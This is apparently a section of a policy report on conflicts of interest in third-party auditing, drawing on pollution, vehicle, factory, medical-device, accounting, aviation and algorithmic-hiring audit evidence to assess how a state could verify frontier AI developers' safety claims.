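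Several comparisons make it less likely that pass rates are higher in busy areas just because the cars there are in better condition, in ways the records don't capture. The sample included 442 facilities that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby competitors. There was also no clear effect for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

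The most convincing comparison is between older cars and newer ones tested under a stricter rule. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can cheat by wiping the stored faults shortly beforehand. Wiping also resets several indicators that show whether the car has driven far enough for the computer to detect a fault. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these indicators unset, but newer cars with only one, which makes cheating harder. For the older cars, each nearby competitor was associated with a rise of 0.25 percentage points in the pass rate. For the newer cars there was almost no effect, which suggests that competition corrupts a test mainly when the rules make cheating easier.

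Bennett and colleagues also argue that new garages lead a "race to the bottom", because their pass rates rise faster with competition than those of established garages. But with no rivals nearby, new garages' pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than that of established ones. Based on the study's estimates, a new garage would need about five close rivals to become more lenient than an established one, and few garages had that many.

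The researchers acknowledge that the study can't prove competition caused the leniency, since garages choose where to open. The garages were also subject to state enforcement. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109.

New York's garages received a fixed fee, as Gujarat's assigned auditors did, but their customers could choose another garage. Bennett and colleagues suggest that fixing the price can make things worse, because it stops garages from competing honestly on price. This raises doubts about Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, which rely on licences to keep competition from lowering standards, because New York's garages were licensed and some of them apparently still competed on leniency.

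### Which auditors report more violations

Clothing, toy and electronics brands often send private "social auditors" to check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the supplier does, so researchers can compare the two arrangements. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, all by one large auditing company. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

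| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 2% more |
| The team is all women, compared with all men | About 5% more |
| The team is mixed, compared with all men | 7% more |

Teams with longer experience at the auditing company also reported more violations, though each additional year added fewer. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no clear difference. So training in auditing skills, such as spotting falsified payrolls, may be a better condition for accreditation than academic qualifications.

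The main weakness of this study is that nobody repeated the audits, so a lower count of violations could mean that the auditor missed something or that the factory had improved. Short and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing different audits of the same factory and adjusting for the usual fall in violations from one audit to the next. Without that adjustment, returning auditors would look lenient simply because they are never at a factory's first audit. The results could still be biased if brands had shifted the cost of audits to suppliers whose factories were improving. In interviews, people at the auditing company said that neither the number of violations nor the rate of improvement affected who paid, and that the company picked its teams mostly by language and availability.

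The 8% difference is far smaller than the effect in Gujarat. The two studies measure different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a difference in who controlled the audits could plausibly explain the gap. In the factory audits, the brand nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay. An auditor who was strict might annoy the supplier but wouldn't necessarily lose the brand's business. In Gujarat's ordinary system, the plant both chose the auditor and paid it. This suggests that the power to choose an auditor may matter more than who pays the fee, though neither study tests that directly.

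### From factories to AI developers

The conflict of interest carries over easily to AI auditing. Duflo and colleagues believe it exists in every third-party audit market, although they caution that their results may not apply outside the setting they studied. Their remedies are harder to transfer, mainly because of how auditors measure risk and how few companies are involved.

A back-check worked in Gujarat because a second inspector could sample the same pipe, use the same laboratory method and compare the result with a legal limit. A claim that a model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons often has no agreed measure or limit. Test results depend on how skilfully the testers question the model, what tools they give it and how long they try. If the auditor finds nothing dangerous and the back-checker does, the auditor may have been dishonest, careless or less skilled. Paying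 for accuracy, as in Gujarat's second year, would then mean paying auditors to agree with the back-checker, even if both were wrong because they used the same weak method.

Back-checks are also better at exposing false reassurances than at confirming true ones. A back-checker who gets a dangerous answer out of a model can show it to the state's experts, who can judge it for themselves. Failing to get one adds only a little confidence, because a better tester might still succeed.

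Some parts of an AI audit could be checked more like a pollution reading. A second team could rerun a recorded test on an identical copy of the model, score the answers again, or check that the developer ran every test it promised in its framework. The developer would have to preserve the exact version that the auditor tested, since a public model might change before the second team arrived. The New York results suggest that tightly specified tests like these would leave an auditor less room to be lenient. But a fixed test could also miss dangers that its designers hadn't thought of, and a developer could prepare for it.

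Scale is the other difficulty. The Gujarat trial covered 473 plants and, in its first year, 42 audit firms, and the researchers could detect bias because they had over 1,100 pairs of audit and back-check readings. If a state had five large developers, each audited once a year, a 20% back-check rate would mean repeating one audit annually. That is far too little to tell a biased auditor from an unlucky one, so the state would need to repeat tests in every audit. It also couldn't run a useful trial of its own with so few developers, so it would have to choose a system without local evidence that it worked.

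Random assignment is also limited when there are few capable verifiers. If there were only three, and one sold consulting to the developer while another had recently hired the developer's staff, only one would be free of conflicts of interest. But even with one or two verifiers to assign, a state would get the main benefit of assignment, which is that the developer can't dismiss an auditor for an honest report.

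Having few verifiers could even help. In New York, garages with no close competitor were the strictest, and Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations. But they add that recent American experience shows even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

A state would also have to decide how long an assignment should last. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. The supply-chain study found that returning auditors reported fewer violations, which favours shorter assignments, but it concerns individual auditors, not firms. A state could therefore keep the same firm at a developer for several years and require it to change the team's members, if the firm had enough specialists.

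## How licensed private verifiers have performed in other industries

The Gujarat trial ran for only two years. Governments have relied on licensed private verifiers in medicine, finance and aviation for much longer, long enough for serious frauds and accidents to test the arrangements. Four of these programmes have detailed records. Because they weren't experiments and differ from one another in many ways, comparing them can suggest why some systems work better than others but can't prove it.

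In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets accredited private reviewers examine applications to sell simpler medical devices. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. In the European Union, private certifiers called notified bodies decide whether manufacturers may sell many medical devices. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hands much of the work of certifying aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees. They are not third parties, but the FAA depends on their technical judgement much as a state would depend on an outside verifier's.

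| | FDA device review | Company audits | EU notified bodies | Aircraft certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits the verifier? | The FDA, for three years at a time | The PCAOB registers the audit firm | A national authority | The FAA authorises a unit inside the manufacturer |
| Who chooses it? | The manufacturer | The company's audit committee | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, though the FAA now approves each new member |
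| Who pays it? | The manufacturer | The company | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, as salary |
| What may it see? | The whole application, but not the FDA's confidential files on other devices | Accounts, records and internal controls | Design and quality documents, and the factory | Almost everything |
| Who receives its findings? | The FDA, in full | The public gets the opinion; the PCAOB can read the working papers | The manufacturer, with notice to the authorities of certificates granted or refused | The manufacturer and the FAA |
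| What legal effect do they have? | A recommendation; the FDA decides | A listed company can't file its annual accounts without an audit | A certificate opens the whole EU market | They count as the FAA's own findings, though the FAA issues the final certificate |

In all four cases, the regulated company chooses and pays its own verifier, so the records can't show whether a state should assign auditors instead. They are more useful for deciding what a regulator should do after the verifier finishes.

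### Device reviewers at the FDA

Congress created the FDA's third-party review programme in 1997. Most lower-risk devices that need the agency's clearance go through a 510(k) application, in which the manufacturer argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For certain types of device, the manufacturer can choose to send the application to a private reviewer instead of the agency, according to the FDA's *510(k) Third-Party Review Program*. The reviewer applies the FDA's criteria, asks the manufacturer to fill any gaps, and forwards the file to the FDA with a recommendation. The agency then has 30 days to decide.

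Few manufacturers use the programme. Private reviewers handled about 2% of all 510(k) applications in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, according to an independent assessment of the FDA by the consultancy Booz Allen. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) counts 77 accepted applications in fiscal 2023, 68 in 2024, 67 in 2025 and 43 in the first half of 2026, so use may be growing again. The report lists nine private reviewers, but two handled 96% of the applications. A state that accredits many AI verifiers could likewise find that one or two do nearly all the verification.

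Between October 2022 and March 2026, 233 of these applications reached a final outcome. The private reviewers had recommended clearance for all of them. The FDA cleared 203 and refused nine, and the other 21 ended without a ruling, mostly because applicants withdrew. The absence of negative recommendations would fit the theory's prediction that auditors will be lenient, but it may also have an innocent explanation, because a reviewer can keep asking for improvements until an application is good enough, and manufacturers may abandon hopeless ones before the FDA sees them. That doesn't explain the nine refusals, about 4% of the FDA's rulings, where the reviewer found the device equivalent and the agency disagreed. Those devices could have gone on sale if the reviewer's decision had been final.

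To provide this protection, the FDA does some of the work twice. In a plan published in 2018, it admitted that re-reviewing the private reviewers' files had become routine for many types of device, which defeated much of the programme's purpose. It aimed for at least 85% of applications to need no substantive re-review by the end of fiscal 2021.

The FDA puts a file on hold when it stops the review clock to ask for more information, so the share of files put on hold gives a rough idea of how much re-review still happens. Booz Allen found that this share fell from 57% in fiscal 2018 to 35% in 2020. From fiscal 2023 to March 2026, the FDA made 64 requests for more information about 233 files, so it put at most 27% of them on hold. That is a large improvement, but probably still short of the FDA's goal of ending routine re-review. Three decades after the programme began, the FDA still lists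 that goal in its draft agreement with the device industry for 2028 to 2032.

Some of the repeated work was about paperwork rather than safety. Booz Allen looked at the FDA's audits of files from 2018 and 2019 and found that problems with labelling, performance testing and the reviewer's own memo were among the most common. Many needed only a clarification or a better justification, not new data.

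Manufacturers don't clearly save time either. In fiscal 2025, the average time from an application's arrival at the private reviewer to the FDA's decision was 141 days. The agency's target average for all 510(k) applications falls from 128 to 112 days over the five years of the draft agreement, and the current agreement has similar targets, MedTech Dive reported. These are targets rather than actual times, but the private reviewers handle the simpler devices, which ought to be quicker. The average for the first half of fiscal 2026 was 106 days, but that excludes 15 applications that were still undecided, which probably include the slowest cases.

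Most of the time saved is the agency's. The agency spent an average of 29 to 41 days on each privately reviewed file in fiscal 2023 to 2025, compared with a goal of 90 days for other 510(k) applications under an earlier agreement.

The 2018 plan also describes how the FDA could repeat less of a reviewer's work while still checking it. The FDA would re-review everything from a new reviewer at first. Once the reviewer had matched the agency's own judgement a set number of times, the FDA would accept several files in a row before auditing one, and it would audit less often as the reviewer's record improved. One bad file could bring back full re-review. Factories use a similar method to inspect batches of parts. The FDA's approach would suit a state that wanted to give AI verifiers more freedom as they proved themselves, though with so few large developers, a useful record would take many years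 to build.

### Company auditors after Enron

Before 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves, and the big audit firms reviewed one another's work. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding large debts in partnerships that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had allowed it to keep off its books. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost far more than the audit fee by reporting honestly. Another Andersen client, the telecoms company WorldCom, admitted to an even larger fraud the next summer. Congress responded by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

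Under the Act, companies still hire and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor instead of the managers whose accounts are in question. The auditor may not sell bookkeeping and certain other services to the same client, and the partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. The Act also created the PCAOB, a non-profit body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to register audit firms, set standards, inspect audits and punish misconduct.

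Audit firms must register with the PCAOB, but it scrutinises them mainly through inspections. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Its inspectors pick individual audits and read the working papers to see whether the firm had enough evidence for the opinion it signed. A firm's deficiency rate is the share of those audits that fail this test.

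The combined share of inspected audits found deficient at the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that it dropped to 8% in 2025. Deloitte and EY had rates of about 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. Of the firms with published counts, EY improved most sharply, from 18 deficient audits out of 64 in 2024 to three out of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The next two firms by size had much higher rates, 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the rate at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

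The 8% and 39% figures measure how often auditors did too little work, and an auditor who does too little can still reach the right answer. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts contain a material error. The rates therefore aren't comparable with the false readings in Gujarat, where a second inspector measured the pollution itself. An AI regulator that only read its verifiers' working papers would learn how careful they had been, but not whether the model was dangerous.

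It is also hard to know whether audits improved so much in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the existing trend would have brought the Big Four's deficiency rate down to about 17%, not 8%. The PCAOB's staff published a study of the improvement when the rate fell in 2024, but they published no explanation for the 2025 fall. The Trump administration has pressed for deregulation, and within a year the PCAOB's leaders were replaced and its budget shrank, as Ellis (2026) notes in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*. Better audits and gentler inspections would both lower the rate, and outsiders can't easily tell which happened because the PCAOB doesn't name the companies whose audits it reviewed.

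In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, treats the fall as meaningful progress but warns that inspections do not fully assess a firm's quality.

Audit firms can also game the inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty after its staff, with help from former PCAOB employees, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. The Gujarat back-checks worked partly because auditors couldn't predict them. With only a handful of AI developers, everyone would know whose audit was next, so a state would have to keep secret which tests it planned to repeat.

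Supervision on this scale is expensive. Accounting Today reported that in one recent year the PCAOB inspected more than 200 firms, reviewed over 880 audits and issued 37 public disciplinary orders, with revenue of about $376 million. That revenue is roughly 36 times New York's reported budget for its whole frontier AI effort, although New York has far fewer companies to oversee.

### Breast implants with a European certificate

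The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, PIP didn't need approval from a public agency. A manufacturer hired a notified body, such as TÜV Rheinland, and if that body was satisfied, the manufacturer could put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the EU.

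TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004 it also certified PIP's silicone implant design, which specified gel from a supplier called Nusil. A criminal investigation later found that PIP had by then been using an unauthorised gel for well over a year. French health inspectors exposed the fraud during a two-day visit in March 2010. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries may have received PIP implants, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*.

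PIP hid the fraud surprisingly badly. According to a 2023 ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 yet made about 20,000 implants that year. It deleted purchases of the unauthorised gel from its database but left the Nusil records unchanged, so anyone who compared the gel bought with the implants made would have noticed the gap. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department on several visits between November 2004 and February 2009 and missed it. PIP's employees hid the unauthorised gel only when they heard that an audit was coming, so the French courts concluded that an unannounced visit would have uncovered the fraud, as would asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

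TÜV gave several reasons why it shouldn't have been expected to make these checks. It argued that matching purchases to production was complicated because PIP bought many materials for many products and held stocks from earlier years. It also cited figures from a French government report, according to which PIP's implants ruptured at about the same rate as other makers' until late 2009. TÜV said nobody had told it that American officials had refused to authorise PIP implants in 2000. The rupture figures are the most relevant to AI because they suggest that a regulator relying on harm to reveal a bad verifier could have waited seven years.

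### What a certifier owes to the people harmed

PIP went into liquidation within weeks of the inspection, so injured women sued the certifier. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, brought a claim in Germany that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In February 2017 the court ruled that the certifier's job under the directive is to protect the people who receive the device, but that national law determines whether they can claim damages (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

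The court also held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. If it has evidence that a device may break the rules, however, it must take every step needed to do its job. Under this test, a notified body that checks very little will find few warning signs, and so will seldom have to do more. The French courts limited this problem by holding TÜV responsible for an anomaly that its auditors should have seen in records they had checked.

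National courts then disagreed. In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim for €40,000, according to DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017). In France the same dispute went back and forth for a decade:

- In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable and ordered it to pay each claimant €3,000, according to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale.
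- An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018.
- In a separate case with thousands of claimants, the Aix court found against TÜV in February 2021. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) called this the first time an appeal court had recognised TÜV's responsibility.
- An appeal court in Versailles had reached a decision in TÜV's favour a month earlier, TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin, in *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. The Paris appeal court then held TÜV partly responsible in May 2021.
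- In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had been negligent. But it sent the question of damages to another court, because the Aix judges had blamed TÜV for certificates going back to 2001, before the fraud began.

Compensation took even longer. In early 2023 an appeal court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). French courts ordered only advance payments while doctors assessed the women's injuries, until the Toulon court made the first final awards on 29 January 2026. It awarded 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, the Spanish news agency EFE reported. This was nearly 16 years after the fraud came to light.

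So injured people in Europe can sometimes hold a verifier liable, but the threat of a lawsuit is a poor substitute for supervision. Liability was uncertain, since German and French judges disagreed about the same company's work for the same client. Damages could also reach about €6.6 billion if all 400,000 women received the average award from 2023. Most of them will probably never claim, but even a fraction of that sum would be more than a small AI testing firm could pay. A state could require verifiers to carry insurance, though an insurer might refuse to cover catastrophic AI risks or charge more than a small firm could afford.

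### Stricter rules for notified bodies

In 2017 the EU replaced the directive with a stricter regulation, which began to apply in May 2021. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers every year and make at least one unannounced visit every five years. They must test samples of high-risk devices, and a lead auditor should not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. European Commission experts join national officials in assessing the notified bodies. For some of the riskiest implants, a panel of independent experts can review the notified body's clinical assessment before the body issues a certificate.

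A minimum of one surprise visit every five years is still low. PIP's fraud lasted a little over seven years, so that minimum would have guaranteed only one surprise visit in that time. Yearly inspections and sample tests would probably have helped more, if the auditors had sampled the gel.

The stricter rules also required notified bodies to apply for designation again, and too few were ready in time to handle the manufacturers who needed new certificates. In 2023 the EU let many older devices stay on sale under their old certificates until as late as the end of 2028. A state that sets high standards for AI verifiers should expect a similar shortage at first, and needs to decide in advance what a developer must do if it can't find a verifier.

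### Boeing employees who certified for the FAA

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't recover.

The FAA has delegated parts of its work for decades because it lacks the staff to check every component of an aircraft. At Boeing, a unit of company engineers confirmed on the FAA's behalf that designs met the rules. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office of around 45 people, or about one official for every 33 employees.

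In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, flight-control software for the 737 MAX, activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about the test, but none had told the agency. When Boeing surveyed its FAA representatives in 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

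An international review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups of officials, which made it difficult for anyone to see how important the system had become. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the safety documents were not updated to match.

Some inquiries blamed delegation, but in January 2020 an advisory committee set up by the US transport secretary concluded that the FAA's system, including delegation, was effective and worth keeping. American passenger airlines, flying aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped to certify, went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. This record supports the committee's view of delegation only weakly, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic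 control also contributed to it.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit, instead of letting the company pick them alone.
- Members of the unit can talk directly to FAA staff, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face fines.
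- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them.
- Before delegating work on critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

These changes helped only in part. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers fewer chances to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. The FAA has been slow to restore the company's powers. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them, but only in alternate weeks.

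### What separates the better records from the worse

A public agency's final say doesn't explain the difference. The FDA has the final say over devices, and its refusals show that it uses that authority. The FAA also had the final say on the 737 MAX, which it certified in March 2017, but it couldn't use its authority well because it didn't know enough about MCAS to ask the right questions.

A more convincing difference is whether someone independent examines the verifier's actual work. The FDA reads the reviewer's memo on every application and reviews the whole file again when it has doubts. The PCAOB reads the working papers of a sample of audits. The FAA had too few staff for the number of people it was overseeing. PIP kept its certificates until public inspectors visited its factory.

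TÜV's auditors relied on scheduled visits and on records that PIP prepared, and they didn't check with the supplier. An AI verifier that reads a developer's test reports without running its own tests would be in the same position. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, knew far more than any outside verifier could have, but the crucial test result stayed inside the company. A verifier therefore needs both the means to find a problem and a duty to report it directly to the regulator.

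The PCAOB also inspects audits of brokerage firms, and its findings there are evidence against this pattern. It found faults in 66% of the audits it selected in 2025 and in more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The same regulator has thus overseen some of the best results and some of the worst. Its inspection programme for brokerage auditors is still temporary, which may explain part of the gap, but inspections alone clearly don't guarantee good audits. The audit firms' size, skills and fear for their reputations probably matter as well.

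The comparison between the four programmes is also unfair in two ways. First, PIP and the 737 MAX are famous because they went wrong, while notified bodies have certified thousands of devices that never caused a scandal, so nobody can work out a failure rate from the disasters alone. Second, the FDA's private reviewers have an easier job than the others. Before the agency lets them review a type of device, it considers whether the device is risky, goes inside the body or keeps the patient alive, and whether experts understand it well. The FDA couldn't tailor the list of eligible devices in this way until the law changed in 2017, and before then the list included some complex devices that suited the programme badly.

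The 2020 aviation law follows a similar principle by requiring the FAA to do more of its own checking when a critical design is new. Both agencies delegate familiar work and look more closely at work that is new and dangerous. Frontier AI models are new, hard to understand and potentially catastrophic, so by these standards checks on their most serious risks would be among the last to hand over to a private verifier. A state without its own testers would have to hand over those checks from the start.

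## Audit laws for algorithms already in force

Auditors of algorithms have had only a few years of practice, mostly under two laws, while the verifiers in those four programmes had decades. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor check their hiring software for bias, and a consumer-protection agency with little technical staff enforces the rule. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to hire an auditor every year. The European Commission receives the reports and can investigate and fine the platforms itself. Both laws depend on private auditors to check companies' claims about complicated software, though neither was written for catastrophic risk.

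### What a New York bias audit computes

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules. They rest on one number, the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

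The department's own example is a tool that picks applicants for interview. These are some of its figures:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White applicants | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
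| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |

The tool treats men and women almost equally, but Black men do worse than would be expected from the figures for sex or race alone. The rules therefore require separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined.

Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison may not help an employer that interviews only the top 5% of candidates, because it doesn't show how many from each group reach the top 5%. When a group is small, one person's score can also change the ratio substantially. In the department's second example, only three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of the highest-scoring groups, a ratio of 0.33. One more high scorer among the 12 would raise it to about 0.44.

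The city sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but an employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might be breaking discrimination law. The required calculations leave out age and disability, and they don't show whether the tool picks good workers.

### Who picks the auditor, and what the public sees

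The employer chooses the auditor or lets the tool's vendor choose. An auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit it can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The auditor needs no registration or accreditation. A vendor can pool data from several employers and give it to one auditor, and an employer can rely on the result if it contributed data or has never used the tool. Pooling is cheap, but it could hide an employer whose results are much worse than the average.

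*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) criticises the rules for leaving the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let the parties exclude some past data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the algorithm-auditing firm Eticas, collected the published audits and built software to automate the calculations. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they list the reliability of the data, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself among the law's problems. In the law's defence, anyone can understand an impact ratio and recalculate it from the published counts, which few AI safety tests allow.

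Before using the tool, the employer must post on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and ratios. It doesn't have to send anything to the city, which would have to find out that the employer was using the tool before it could impose a fine. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer about $546,000.

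### Employers that posted nothing

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. The main study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), dates from the same period. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires, and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

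The other employers did not necessarily break the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a human decision. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as other factors needs no audit. Outsiders can't see how recruiters weigh a score, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

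The same discretion may also skew the published audits. Nearly all of those in the study reported ratios above 0.8. The audits can't show whether most hiring tools are fair by this measure or whether employers with bad results decided that their tools weren't covered.

The law was also supposed to help job applicants, but Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which covers the same study, concludes that applicants can't be expected to find or use the documents. This weakens enforcement too, because the city relied on applicants to complain.

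### The Comptroller checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The city had examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has ruled that these were violations. The sample also excludes employers that published no audit,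 because the city took the 32 names from research that listed companies with published audits.

The complaints system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department's commissioner at the time had told the city council that few complaints had arrived (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). With a helpline this unreliable, the low number of complaints was very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

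Mayuga had a reasonable defence. Her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and the previous city administration had given it no new resources to develop any. But the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had experts available, and the Comptroller found that the department rarely used them.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and couldn't afford to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to read published audits more carefully. Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations such as missing audits without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the problems the Comptroller had found.

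Enforcement may be changing. The city has a new mayor, and Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, runs the department. The mayor plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450, and in September 2026 Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). In October the department and two other city agencies warned that companies can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The department's largest settlement that autumn, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay, so it doesn't show that enforcement of the audit law has improved.

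Other states have been slow to copy the audit requirement. Connecticut drew on Local Law 144 for its law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, but it requires employers to notify applicants rather than commission bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut employers accused of discrimination can offer evidence of anti-bias testing, which gives them a reason to test voluntarily.

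### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives companies less discretion. The Commission designates platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each one to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers its duties under the Act, such as moderating illegal content, giving researchers access to data, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks", including those to elections and children's safety.

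The platform still chooses the auditor. It also pays the auditor, as Google (2025) notes in a formal response to its own audit. The Act restricts what other services the auditor can sell to the platform and bans fees that depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

Rules that the Commission adopted in October 2023 require DSA auditors to reach "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor must gather enough evidence to say whether the platform complied, whereas an accountant doing a weaker review might report only that nothing suspicious came up. The auditor rates the platform's compliance as positive, positive with comments, or negative.

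If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend improvements. The platform then has a month to write a report on how it will carry them out, or why it won't. The Commission and the regulator in the platform's home country receive the complete audit report, and the public later gets a version from which the platform may remove confidential material. New York City has no equivalent to either step.

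### What the first two rounds found

All 19 services the Commission designated in 2023 had to report in the first round, according to KPMG (2025), and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts 19 providers that published audits at the end of 2024. The second round, a year later, covered 23 services. The auditors were willing to criticise their clients to some extent. In the second round, content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

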